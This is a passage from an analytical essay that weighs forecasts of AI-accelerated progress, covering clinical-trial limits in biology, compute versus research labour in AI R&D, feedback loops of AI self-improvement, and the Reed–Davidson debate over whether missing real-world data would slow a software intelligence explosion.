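He observes that a few discoveries, about one a year, arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new tools for measuring or altering living things. He believes that more talent could produce ten times as many, because the same few people tend to make them, often on small budgets and years after they became possible. Many don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on them at the same time.

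That is plausible, but the evidence has other explanations. Scientists who succeed once get better students, equipment and funding, which would help them succeed again even if they weren't exceptionally clever. Some discoveries also came late because they needed data that wasn't available earlier. In 2005, biologists matched CRISPR sequences to the DNA of viruses and concluded that CRISPR was probably an immune system. Laboratories had read much of that viral DNA only since the 1980s.

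The forecast is also sensitive to the length of trials. Suppose AI multiplies the rate of new treatments by ten from the first day, and each treatment needs half a year of laboratory work followed by a trial lasting $t$ years. After $W$ years, the treatments that have finished their trials are worth

$$10\,(W - 0.5 - t)$$

years of progress at the old rate.

| Length of trials | After 5 years | After 10 years |
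|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 35 years' worth | 85 years' worth |
| 3 years | 15 years' worth | 65 years' worth |
| 7 years | none | 25 years' worth |

Treatments already in trials at the start of the period would add a few years' worth to each figure. If a drug takes about a year from start to finish, as Amodei expects, his ten-year forecast is reasonable and his five-year one is a little optimistic. If trials take seven years, which isn't unusual today for all three phases together, even the ten-year forecast fails for treatments. It could still come true for basic biology, which doesn't need human trials.

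The calculation also assumes that hospitals could run ten times as many trials. If the number of available patients stayed the same, each trial would have a tenth as many, and by the formula for group sizes the drugs would have to work about 3.2 times as well. If an AI produced ten times as many mediocre drugs, most of them would be left waiting for trials.

Amodei's tenfold figure seems possible for laboratory tools, and for treatments with large effects that show within months. It looks much too high for ageing and other slow diseases, at least until someone finds a faster way to measure them. He recognises the problem, and hopes AI will develop animal and cell models good enough to predict what happens in people. AlphaFold is the best reason to think such predictions are possible, but it relied on fifty years of measurements, so they may not come quickly.

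## AI research, where computation supplies the feedback

An AI researcher can test whether a new design improves language models by training two small models, one with the change and one without, and comparing their losses. This experiment is a computation, so more chips bring the answer sooner, whereas a biologist testing whether a drug slows ageing has to wait for people to grow old.

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens of text takes about $6ND$ operations, so trying out a design with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens takes about $1.2\times10^{20}$. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that an AI chip can do at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second and that training runs reach 15 to 35 percent of that. At 35 percent, one chip would need four days for the test, and 100 chips would need about an hour.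 A test at the size of Chinchilla would take one chip 54 years, but 10,000 chips could finish it in two days.

Training always takes some time because it adjusts the parameters many times in a row, and each adjustment starts from the last, so a developer can't usefully split one run among an unlimited number of chips. But successful research shortens the wait, which no result from the metformin trial could do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient.

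A shortage of feedback in AI research is therefore largely a shortage of compute. The dispute is then over whether a lot of clever thinking can make up for too few chips.

### Where the compute goes

AI companies use most of their research compute for something other than training the models they release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, which disclosed their spending when they went public.

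| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest pays for synthetic data and for models that the companies never release, as well as for experiments. The figures are also rough, because OpenAI's total comes from investor documents that journalists saw before the year was over, and Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over. The table shows spending, and experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

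Even people who expect AI to take over AI research quickly expect experiments to still require a lot of compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid progress, projects that the leading company will use 35 percent of its compute for experiments and only 5 to 10 percent to run the AIs doing the research.

### A hundred times more researchers

Suppose AI systems did the work of 100 times as many researchers while the stock of chips stayed the same. The effect on research output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between compute $K$ and research labour $L$. If the two inputs have equal weight, a standard formula for output is

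$$F(K,L) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Let both inputs start at 1, so that output also starts at 1. With σ = 0.5, raising labour to 100 gives

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100^{-1}\right)^{-1} \approx 1.98$$

and with σ = 2 it gives

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100^{1/2}\right)^{2} \approx 30$$

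| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

Any value of σ below 1 limits what extra labour can achieve, but the limit can be very high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that if σ = 0.83, unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times faster. At that pace, ten years of progress would take four months. People who accept that compute and labour are complements can therefore still disagree about whether a shortage of chips would prevent an extremely fast rise in capability.

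There is also some evidence against very low values of σ. In the LessWrong discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a commenter argued that if σ were low, either labour or compute would have become a hard bottleneck by now, because the ratio between them has already varied by several factors of ten. Neither has. The author accepted this argument for compute in general, but found it weaker if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, since those take more compute as the models grow.

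### Two readings of the same spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from what AI companies bought. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. For each year they estimated the number of staff, their pay, the price of computation and the amount of research compute. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible will choose inputs so that

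$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

where $w$ is the wage and $p$ is the price of a unit of computation. If wages double relative to the price of computation, a company with σ = 0.5 will use 1.4 times as much compute per employee. With σ = 2.58 it will use six times as much.

Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of the elasticity is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. In the example above, 100 times the labour would then raise output about 35-fold. Their alternative version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, 100 times the labour would add nothing.

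The same history can support both numbers. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the largest models come to need 1,000 times as many calculations, so a full-size experiment costs 100 times more. Suppose also that an AI company spends a growing share of its budget on chips. If research depends on raw compute, the company is replacing expensive people with cheap calculation, as it would if compute and researchers were substitutes. But if research depends on full-size experiments, the growing share means the company is paying more and more for something it can't do without, which is what happens with complements.

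Another weakness of the second estimate is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it always equalled a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments the same every year, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which probably helps explain why the equation fits 98 percent of the variation. Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that the ratio may be far too low, since OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on its final training runs.

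The baseline estimate isn't secure either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements. Neither estimate should do much to change an existing view.

### An experiment that could settle it

A company could settle much of this by giving its research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues recommend this but expect it to be expensive. They suggest replacing some of the human labour with AI labour, or simply asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill also argue that experiments are the best way forward because the existing data and assumptions are shaky.

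Doubling the labour is probably too small a change, though. In the equal-weight formula, it raises output by 33 percent if σ = 0.5 and by 46 percent if σ = 2, and a manager estimating the effect by guesswork couldn't tell these apart. Ten times the labour would multiply output by 1.8 in the first case and by 4.3 in the second, a difference that a trial might well detect.

Learning how well small experiments predict large ones would be just as useful. If results at a thousandth of full size reliably carry over, a company can run 1,000 experiments with the computation that one full-size experiment needs. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an ability to extrapolate that stays constant doesn't affect σ. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, they would need fewer full-size experiments for each discovery, much as a clever biologist might need fewer rounds of trials. A company could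 test this by having people and AI systems forecast the results of large training runs from small ones.

### When does progress accelerate?

Even if thinking can replace experiments, progress may slow because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Forecasters often summarise this effect with a parameter, $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

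Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates a world in which AI has automated AI research, the compute for experiments stays constant and the amount of AI labour is proportional to the level of software. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last one, but twice as many workers do it. If they never duplicate each other's work and experiments don't hold them back, the time per doubling changes as

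$$d_{n+1} = d_n \cdot \frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

so progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

| $r$ | First doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 8 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 1.5 months |

The published estimates fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Most ranges around these values include 1.

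All these figures come from periods when compute was growing, and some of the gains may have depended on that growth. The MIT study of algorithmic progress accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli calculates that changes whose value depends on scale contributed 2,700-fold, so the other changes contributed only about 2.6-fold, or 9 percent a year. Staff at leading laboratories have recently grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency from these other changes by that of staff gives an $r$ of about 0.1, at which the second doubling would take hundreds of times as long as the first. The two rates cover different periods, so the result only roughly indicates how much difference scale could make.

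Cunningham and colleagues give a good reason not to take such a low value literally. Researchers may have found improvements that work at large scale because they expected more compute every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for improvements that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody has measured how many such improvements remain, and the scale problem is still a reason to trust the higher estimates of $r$ less.

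Better software might also fail to relieve the shortage of experiments. If a useful experiment has to be close in size to the largest model of the time, a gain in efficiency reduces the computation needed for the experiments and for the model they prepare for by the same proportion. The company could then run no more experiments per model than before. If a useful experiment only has to train a model of today's ability, each gain would reduce the computation it needs.

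### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

A calculation based on $r$ alone treats many weak researchers as equivalent to one strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute.

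A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If AI becomes cheaper to run but can't take on new tasks, the tasks left to people hold back the whole. If AI takes on new tasks without becoming cheaper, the same chips have to cover more work. Each kind of progress has its own version of $r$:

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} \qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

The efficiency return, $r_E$, is the growth rate of efficiency, $g_\nu$, divided by the growth rate of research labour, $g_R$. Tadepalli puts these rates at 0.92 and 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale, so $r_E$ is 1.07.

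The capability return, $r_C$, relies on METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Here $g_h$ is the horizon's growth rate, $s$ is the fraction of that growth that comes from better software, and $k$ describes how research work is spread across short and long tasks. With Tadepalli's value of 1.31 for $k$, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work left to people. He gets an $r_C$ of 3.45 using 0.61 for σ, which here applies between research tasks.

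Both returns are above 1, but $r_E$ only barely. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect what existing studies have found. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the draws, which is a sturdier result. He therefore mainly recommends better measuring how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of ability.

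The model leaves out compute for experiments, as Tadepalli acknowledges, so it can show whether AI might supply enough thinking for an explosion, but not whether there would be enough chips to test the ideas. The capability estimate also relies on very little evidence about long projects. Of the 96 tasks behind the figure for $k$, only 15 took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. Including tasks down to one hour lowers $k$ from 1.31 to 0.52.

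### How strong is the feedback loop now?

AI already helps with AI research, so one can ask whether each improvement speeds up the next by enough to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three numbers, where each number is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent:

$$\underbrace{\text{return to research}}_{\approx\, 1} \times \underbrace{\text{effect of capability on research effort}}_{?} \times \underbrace{\text{effect of algorithms on capability}}_{\approx\, 6.5} > 1$$

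They put the return to research at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Each extra point on the index then has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since said in a company survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is

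$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9 percent a point. By this measure, the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. The fourfold figure is also self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high.

However, an average can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

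An acceleration could also stop soon after it begins. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for that stage, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would then stall until AI learned to improve the other stage.

Each turn of the loop also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between an improvement in capability and the faster research that results from it. A company has to train, test and deploy a better model before its researchers can use it. More chips can shorten training, but some testing may depend on people.

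The stock of chips can also grow. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. More capable models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, so progress could continue even if software improvements alone can't sustain it. Adding chips is slower than improving software because it requires manufacturing them and building data centres.

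### What AI has done for AI research so far

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The feedback is ideal, since anyone can run the code and time it. METR (2026) used the contest to compare the cost of improvements made by people and by AI agents working alone. Each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

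This suggests that agents soon run out of easy improvements, and that running them for longer is a poor substitute for human ideas. The evidence is thin, because the agents' results come from a single run. The study also leaves out the usual arrangement, in which a researcher decides when to use AI, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* points out.

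Anthropic has reported a much more impressive result, a 52-fold speedup on one task that required making training code run faster. But it has also reported no sustained doubling of its overall rate of progress. Both claims are self-reported, and both can be true. If real training runs already use 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed, as Denain and Wu assume, then using the chips better could make those runs at most three to seven times faster. A large speedup on a test program therefore doesn't mean that a company can speed up its own training runs by a similar amount.

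Anthropic also says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. As with the developers on GitHub, an increase in code doesn't mean an equal increase in finished work. If writing code used to take half the time of a research project and now takes an eighth as long, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

Most of the evidence for larger effects comes from the companies or from their employees' impressions. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company had sorted the work into 378 categories and used its own models to rate how automated each was. As Tadepalli notes, it published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to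 2 times as productive.

Controlled trials are rarer than surveys, and their results are less favorable to AI. In early 2025, METR studied 16 experienced programmers working on 246 real tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tools made them less productive. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about present productivity, but it is a reason not to rely on surveys alone.

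AI's ability to decide what to investigate is even harder to measure. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with its models' and found that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. This comparison is also Anthropic's own, and it tested the choice of the next step in an existing project, which is easier than carrying out a whole project well.

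*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) independently tested agents on whole projects. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, ended in much the same way.

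Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models may do better. Still, the failures came after the part of the work that a computer can check. The agents could find out whether their code ran and what their experiments measured, but experienced researchers had to judge whether the finished work was good.

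## Whether missing data would stop a rapid rise in capability

If AI systems overcome that weakness and can do whole research projects as well as experienced researchers, many forecasters think progress could become extremely fast. AI would take over AI research, rapidly improve its own software inside data centres, and then learn the rest of the economy's work, from accounting to running a factory. AI 2027 suggests that within a year of fully automating coding, AI could be far better than the best people at every kind of mental work.

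Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, says the rapid stage starts when an AI company would make as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Together, the AIs and researchers would achieve much more, because people could leave the detailed work to the AIs and spend perhaps ten times as long deciding what to work on. Davidson guesses that this could multiply research labour by ten. If labour and compute matter equally, software would then improve about $10^{0.5} \approx 3$ times as fast.

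Davidson accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay the arrival of that point. The dispute is mainly about what would happen afterwards.

### Reed's case for learning in the real world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research would not soon produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Reed expects an AI confined to a data centre to earn ever higher test scores without getting much better at the work the tests are supposed to represent.

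He first observes that models get good at what they have practised. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but still lose at noughts and crosses. Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, describes an engineer spending a week on an environment to correct one failure in a leading model. If every skill takes a week of specialist work, a model that masters AI research won't automatically gain other skills.

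That pace needn't last, since an AI that could do the engineer's job could do thousands of weeks of that work at once. But it would still have to recognise good performance, and Reed thinks that in most fields AI companies lack the data for this. The internet is full of advice and commentary about work but has few records of people doing it step by step. Programming is an exception because the code is itself the work. For most other jobs, he says, training a model on text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

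To show how much the records matter, Reed asks how good models would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that AI developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for the missing data. Ten billion hours is about five million years of full-time work. He thinks AI companies face the same lack of data for most other jobs.

Better sample efficiency wouldn't help with data that don't exist, because even a learner that needs a thousandth as many examples still needs some. Reed doubts, for instance, that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. He accepts that AI could help design drones, but he thinks it would need advice from soldiers at the front and would need to see its prototypes crash.

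### Can an AI simulate what it hasn't seen?

An AI company might try to give its AI the missing practice in simulation. Reed objects that the AI couldn't tell whether it was improving. He cites METR's finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass automatic tests. Tests can be this unreliable even in programming, where checking is relatively easy, so he sees little hope for a simulated test of how to run a restaurant or win a presidential election.

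Data from inside AI companies support part of this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on test results with measurements of real work at OpenAI and Google, and finds that the forecasts greatly overestimate how long a task AI can complete. At an 80 percent success rate, the length of tasks AI could complete in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. However, OpenAI could detect the gap because it had real research work to measure, and an AI improving itself there could measure that work too. The finding therefore casts more doubt on the forecasts than on what an AI could learn inside the company.

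Reed's other objection to simulation is that some data don't exist until people make choices. He calls this a Hayekian point, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy relies on is scattered among millions of people and that prices bring it together. Nobody knows how many customers will pay 30 euros for a new dish until a restaurant offers it. Even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator would lack this information, because the customers haven't decided yet.

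Hayek's argument is a good one against perfect simulation, but a weaker one against superhuman ability. A human restaurateur can't predict demand perfectly either, but opens the restaurant anyway. An AI could do the job far better if it made better guesses from past sales and corrected its mistakes sooner. It would still have to wait for customers to come, just as a drug designer has to wait to see whether patients recover. This wait limits how quickly an AI could get results in a market more than how skilled it could become. Hayek's argument matters most for new products and for markets that AI itself is changing, because past sales are a poor guide there.

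Reed concludes that an AI would have to work throughout the economy before it could become superintelligent in most fields. He makes an exception for programming and some legal and marketing work, because AI companies do these things themselves and can learn from the results. A company could also build its own factories and record the workers, but that would also take a lot of time and money.

### Patel's emphasis on learning at work

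Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also expects AI to improve mainly through experience at work, but he gives a different reason for the shortage. He points out that people can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little training and then do useful work with them, so the robots are evidently good enough. If the software learned as well as a person does, Patel argues, companies wouldn't have to collect data on dishes and laundry from a thousand homes.

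Patel describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel agrees, but thinks the researcher missed why people are useful. Nobody wants to build a training system for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. A human assistant could learn both tasks from a few corrections.

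In this view, AI lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience on the job and retain the lessons. In December 2025, Patel expected that AI might need another 5 to 10 years to do this as well as people. Copies of the AI at work in different jobs could then send what they had learned back to a central model. He expects diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their clients and the next thousand would learn less. Progress would be fast but spread over many workplaces, and Patel doubts that any one company would get far ahead.

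Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers could invent continual learning while lacking a child's ability to learn. This isn't convincing by itself, because people can build things with abilities they lack. AlphaZero's designers couldn't play chess at its level, and people built aeroplanes without being able to fly. An automated researcher that learns slowly might still test a million ideas for a better learning algorithm. Slow learning would be a bigger obstacle if good research depends on judgement that can only be learned from experience.

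Patel's view also poses a problem for Reed's. If a better learner could learn a job from a few corrections, the millions of missing records wouldn't matter much, and the remaining delay would be the time needed to get some experience. Davidson's argument starts from that possibility.

### Davidson's answer

In the September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, Davidson grants that automating the whole economy with today's methods would require enormous amounts of data. But he expects AI to become superhuman at AI research first, then invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, and use it to learn everything else.

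Davidson argues that an algorithm developed on computer tasks could also work in a hospital or a factory, and that people who doubt this confuse a trained network with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also worked for images, sound and controlling robots. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, but people have also used it to learn string theory.

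These examples support the distinction, but they don't show how far a new algorithm would transfer. AlphaZero's method transferred between games with exact rules and an immediate, correct score. The transformer needed large amounts of new data in each field. Human learning transferred much further, but it evolved in the physical world, where feedback is often late and unclear. An AI company would instead develop its algorithm on tasks that a computer can score, then apply it to tasks that a computer can't.

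Davidson suggests that researchers could develop a learning algorithm on mathematics and coding, then test how quickly it learns very different computer tasks, such as playing *World of Warcraft*, using specialised accounting software or navigating a badly designed government website. They could also include a few physical tasks and keep changing the algorithm until it does well on all of them. Evolution produced a general learner without any such plan.

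Reed doubts that researchers could judge learning algorithms properly without a varied set of real problems. Davidson's proposal answers much of this objection, since computer tasks vary greatly. But they may not vary enough in how long their results take to appear. If every practice task gives its result within hours, the tests won't show whether an algorithm can learn from a decision whose consequences appear a year later. Researchers could simulate such delays, but the simulated consequences would only be as realistic as the researchers' understanding of the job.

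Davidson also considers several possible ways to improve sample efficiency: better training algorithms, synthetic data, in-context learning over much longer periods, and a search for entirely new approaches. He is unsure whether training from scratch will ever become as efficient as human learning, partly because it's unclear how much the efficiency of language model training has improved so far. He has more hope for in-context learning, if models can carry forward their internal representations instead of only written notes.

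### Three hundred years of experience in four months

Once such an algorithm existed, it would still need experience of each job. Davidson suggests that 1,000 people per job could record their screens and wear cameras on their heads. Four months of this would give

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{4}{12} \approx 333$$

years of experience, which he rounds to 300. Recording a thousand different jobs would take a million workers. If each received $5,000 for taking part, the total would be $5 billion. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on external data has already reached billions a year, so the money is within reach.

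At 2,000 working hours a year, 333 years is about 670,000 hours. The low end of Reed's guess for programming without the internet is ten billion hours, about 15,000 times as much. The two figures are compatible because Reed assumes current learning methods, while Davidson assumes the AI learns as efficiently as a human. So whether four months would be enough depends almost entirely on whether the AI had already found a much better way to learn.

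Even an excellent learner would learn less from a thousand four-month recordings than from 300 years in the job, because no recording shows both a decision and its effects a year later. A manager's recording might include a hiring decision or the consequences of an old one, but rarely both. Researchers could fill some of the gaps from company records. The gaps hardly matter for jobs with quick results, such as cooking or customer service, but they matter a great deal for a job like planning a power station.

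Recordings also need work before a model can learn from them. Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, describes a system that turned about 1,900 hours of first-person video into more than 18,000 hours of training data for robots. Processing can therefore make a recording much more useful, although Lorica stresses how much machinery this takes.

Transformer asked Reed about a more ambitious version of the idea, in which every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wears a camera, explains the work aloud and helps the AI when it gets stuck. He thinks gathering enough data to begin would take months, the first attempt would fail, and developers would need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects delays like these to add several years. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds RL environments, gave a similar account of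 current practice. His company needs expert attackers to design computer security exercises, and there are only so many to hire. He said that trying to expand too fast just produces "slop".

Their experience is good evidence about present methods but weaker evidence about the future Davidson forecasts, in which AI does most of the processing and checking. Still, he gives no reason to think the first round of recording would succeed. If success took three rounds of four months each, the process would last a year.

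Reed and Davidson both expect AI to need real-world experience before it can do most jobs. Davidson thinks it could get this within about a year in competitive industries, after a rapid rise in capability inside the data centre. But Reed expects the rise itself to be only as fast as AI can gather experience.

### The slowdowns Davidson accepts

Davidson also concedes that a shortage of data would slow the rise inside the data centre. For most of AI's history, developers could improve their training data by finding better human work. They filtered out bad text and then paid experts for demonstrations. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that people can easily provide.

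To surpass the best human researchers, an AI would need training data that shows better work than theirs, which nobody could simply collect. It could produce such data by thinking for a long time about a problem, recording its best solution, and training the next model to reach that solution quickly. It could also set itself problems that are harder to solve than to check. Human experts already write tasks that they can't solve but whose answers they can verify.

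Thinking longer produces better data only if the answers keep improving. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, 2026), James Tillman distinguishes two kinds of model. The first stops improving once it uses more computation on a task than it did in training, while the second continues to improve. He thinks AI companies began to master the second kind only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. Large gains are more likely in mathematics or computer security, where a model can recognise partial progress. So data better than humans can produce may become plentiful for mathematics long before it does for research judgement.

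The other slowdown, which Davidson calls the "paradigm tax", comes from the lack of training data about new ideas. Today's models understand the transformer well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. When an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. A few papers written by the AI wouldn't be enough to teach a model that still learns much less efficiently than a person, so an AI that makes its own expertise out of date might fall back below human level.

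The AI could write the missing tutorials and programs itself, but this would take computation, and the results may be less useful for training than human writing. Developers could test now how much the missing material matters by removing all mention of a known technique from a model's training text, giving the model only the original paper, and measuring how well it uses the technique. This test would be a useful addition to the experiments Ho and Whitfill have proposed for isolating the contribution of data to software progress.

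Davidson doesn't expect the amount of data available to be much of a problem. Researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment, so running more experiments doesn't require more text. A software intelligence explosion would also have to rely on getting more from a fixed amount of compute, and that amount would limit how much data a model could read anyway.

### Would progress still accelerate?

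Davidson argues that these handicaps would slow progress without preventing it from accelerating, because each would make every step harder by about the same proportion. In his example, AI would need four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the handicaps, the steps might take six months and a month and a half, so the second would still be four times as fast as the first.

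A longer series shows how much depends on the handicap staying the same. Suppose the first step takes 12 months without a handicap and each later step takes two thirds as long as the one before. The steps take 12, 8, 5.3 months and so on. However many steps there are, the total never exceeds

$$\frac{12}{1-\tfrac{2}{3}} = 36$$

months. If every step takes 50 percent longer, the limit rises to 54 months, but each step is still shorter than the last.

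Now let the handicap start at 1.5 and grow by a factor $g$ with each step. Step $k$ then takes

$$t_k = 12 \times 1.5 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\,g\right)^{k-1}$$

months. Progress accelerates only if $\tfrac{2}{3}g$ is less than 1, which means that $g$ must be less than 1.5.

| Handicap | First five steps (months) | Time for five steps | Limit for all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6, 2.4 | 31 months | 36 months |
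| Always 1.5 | 18, 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 | 47 months | 54 months |
| Starts at 1.5, grows by 1.2 per step | 18, 14.4, 11.5, 9.2, 7.4 | 61 months | 90 months |
| Starts at 1.5, grows by 1.5 per step | 18, 18, 18, 18, 18 | 90 months | none |
| Four extra months per step | 16, 12, 9.3, 7.6, 6.4 | 51 months | none |

Davidson's arithmetic is therefore right if the handicap is a constant percentage, and progress still accelerates if the handicap grows a little. The acceleration ends when the handicap grows as fast as the steps would otherwise shrink. If $g$ were greater than 1.5, each step would take longer than the last.

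The bottom row of the table shows a different kind of constant handicap, in which each step requires four months of data gathering that nothing can shorten. The steps keep getting shorter but never take less than four months. The delay adds a third to the first step and more than doubles the fourth. Because a fixed delay adds a larger percentage to each successive step, it matters whether the missing data come from computation or from waiting.

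The steps are an idealisation, because nobody has defined equal steps of intelligence or measured how long they take. The example shows what Davidson needs to assume, but not which row is closest to the truth.

### What could keep the handicap constant?

Davidson's main argument is that once AI has passed the human ceiling, neither the next step nor the one after it can draw on better human data. He therefore sees no reason why the loss should hurt the later step more. He also considers a model in which data become gradually harder to improve as they approach the ceiling. In that model, this difficulty has already been slowing progress a little each year, and passing the ceiling would end that effect. Progress would then accelerate more than forecasts based on past trends suggest.

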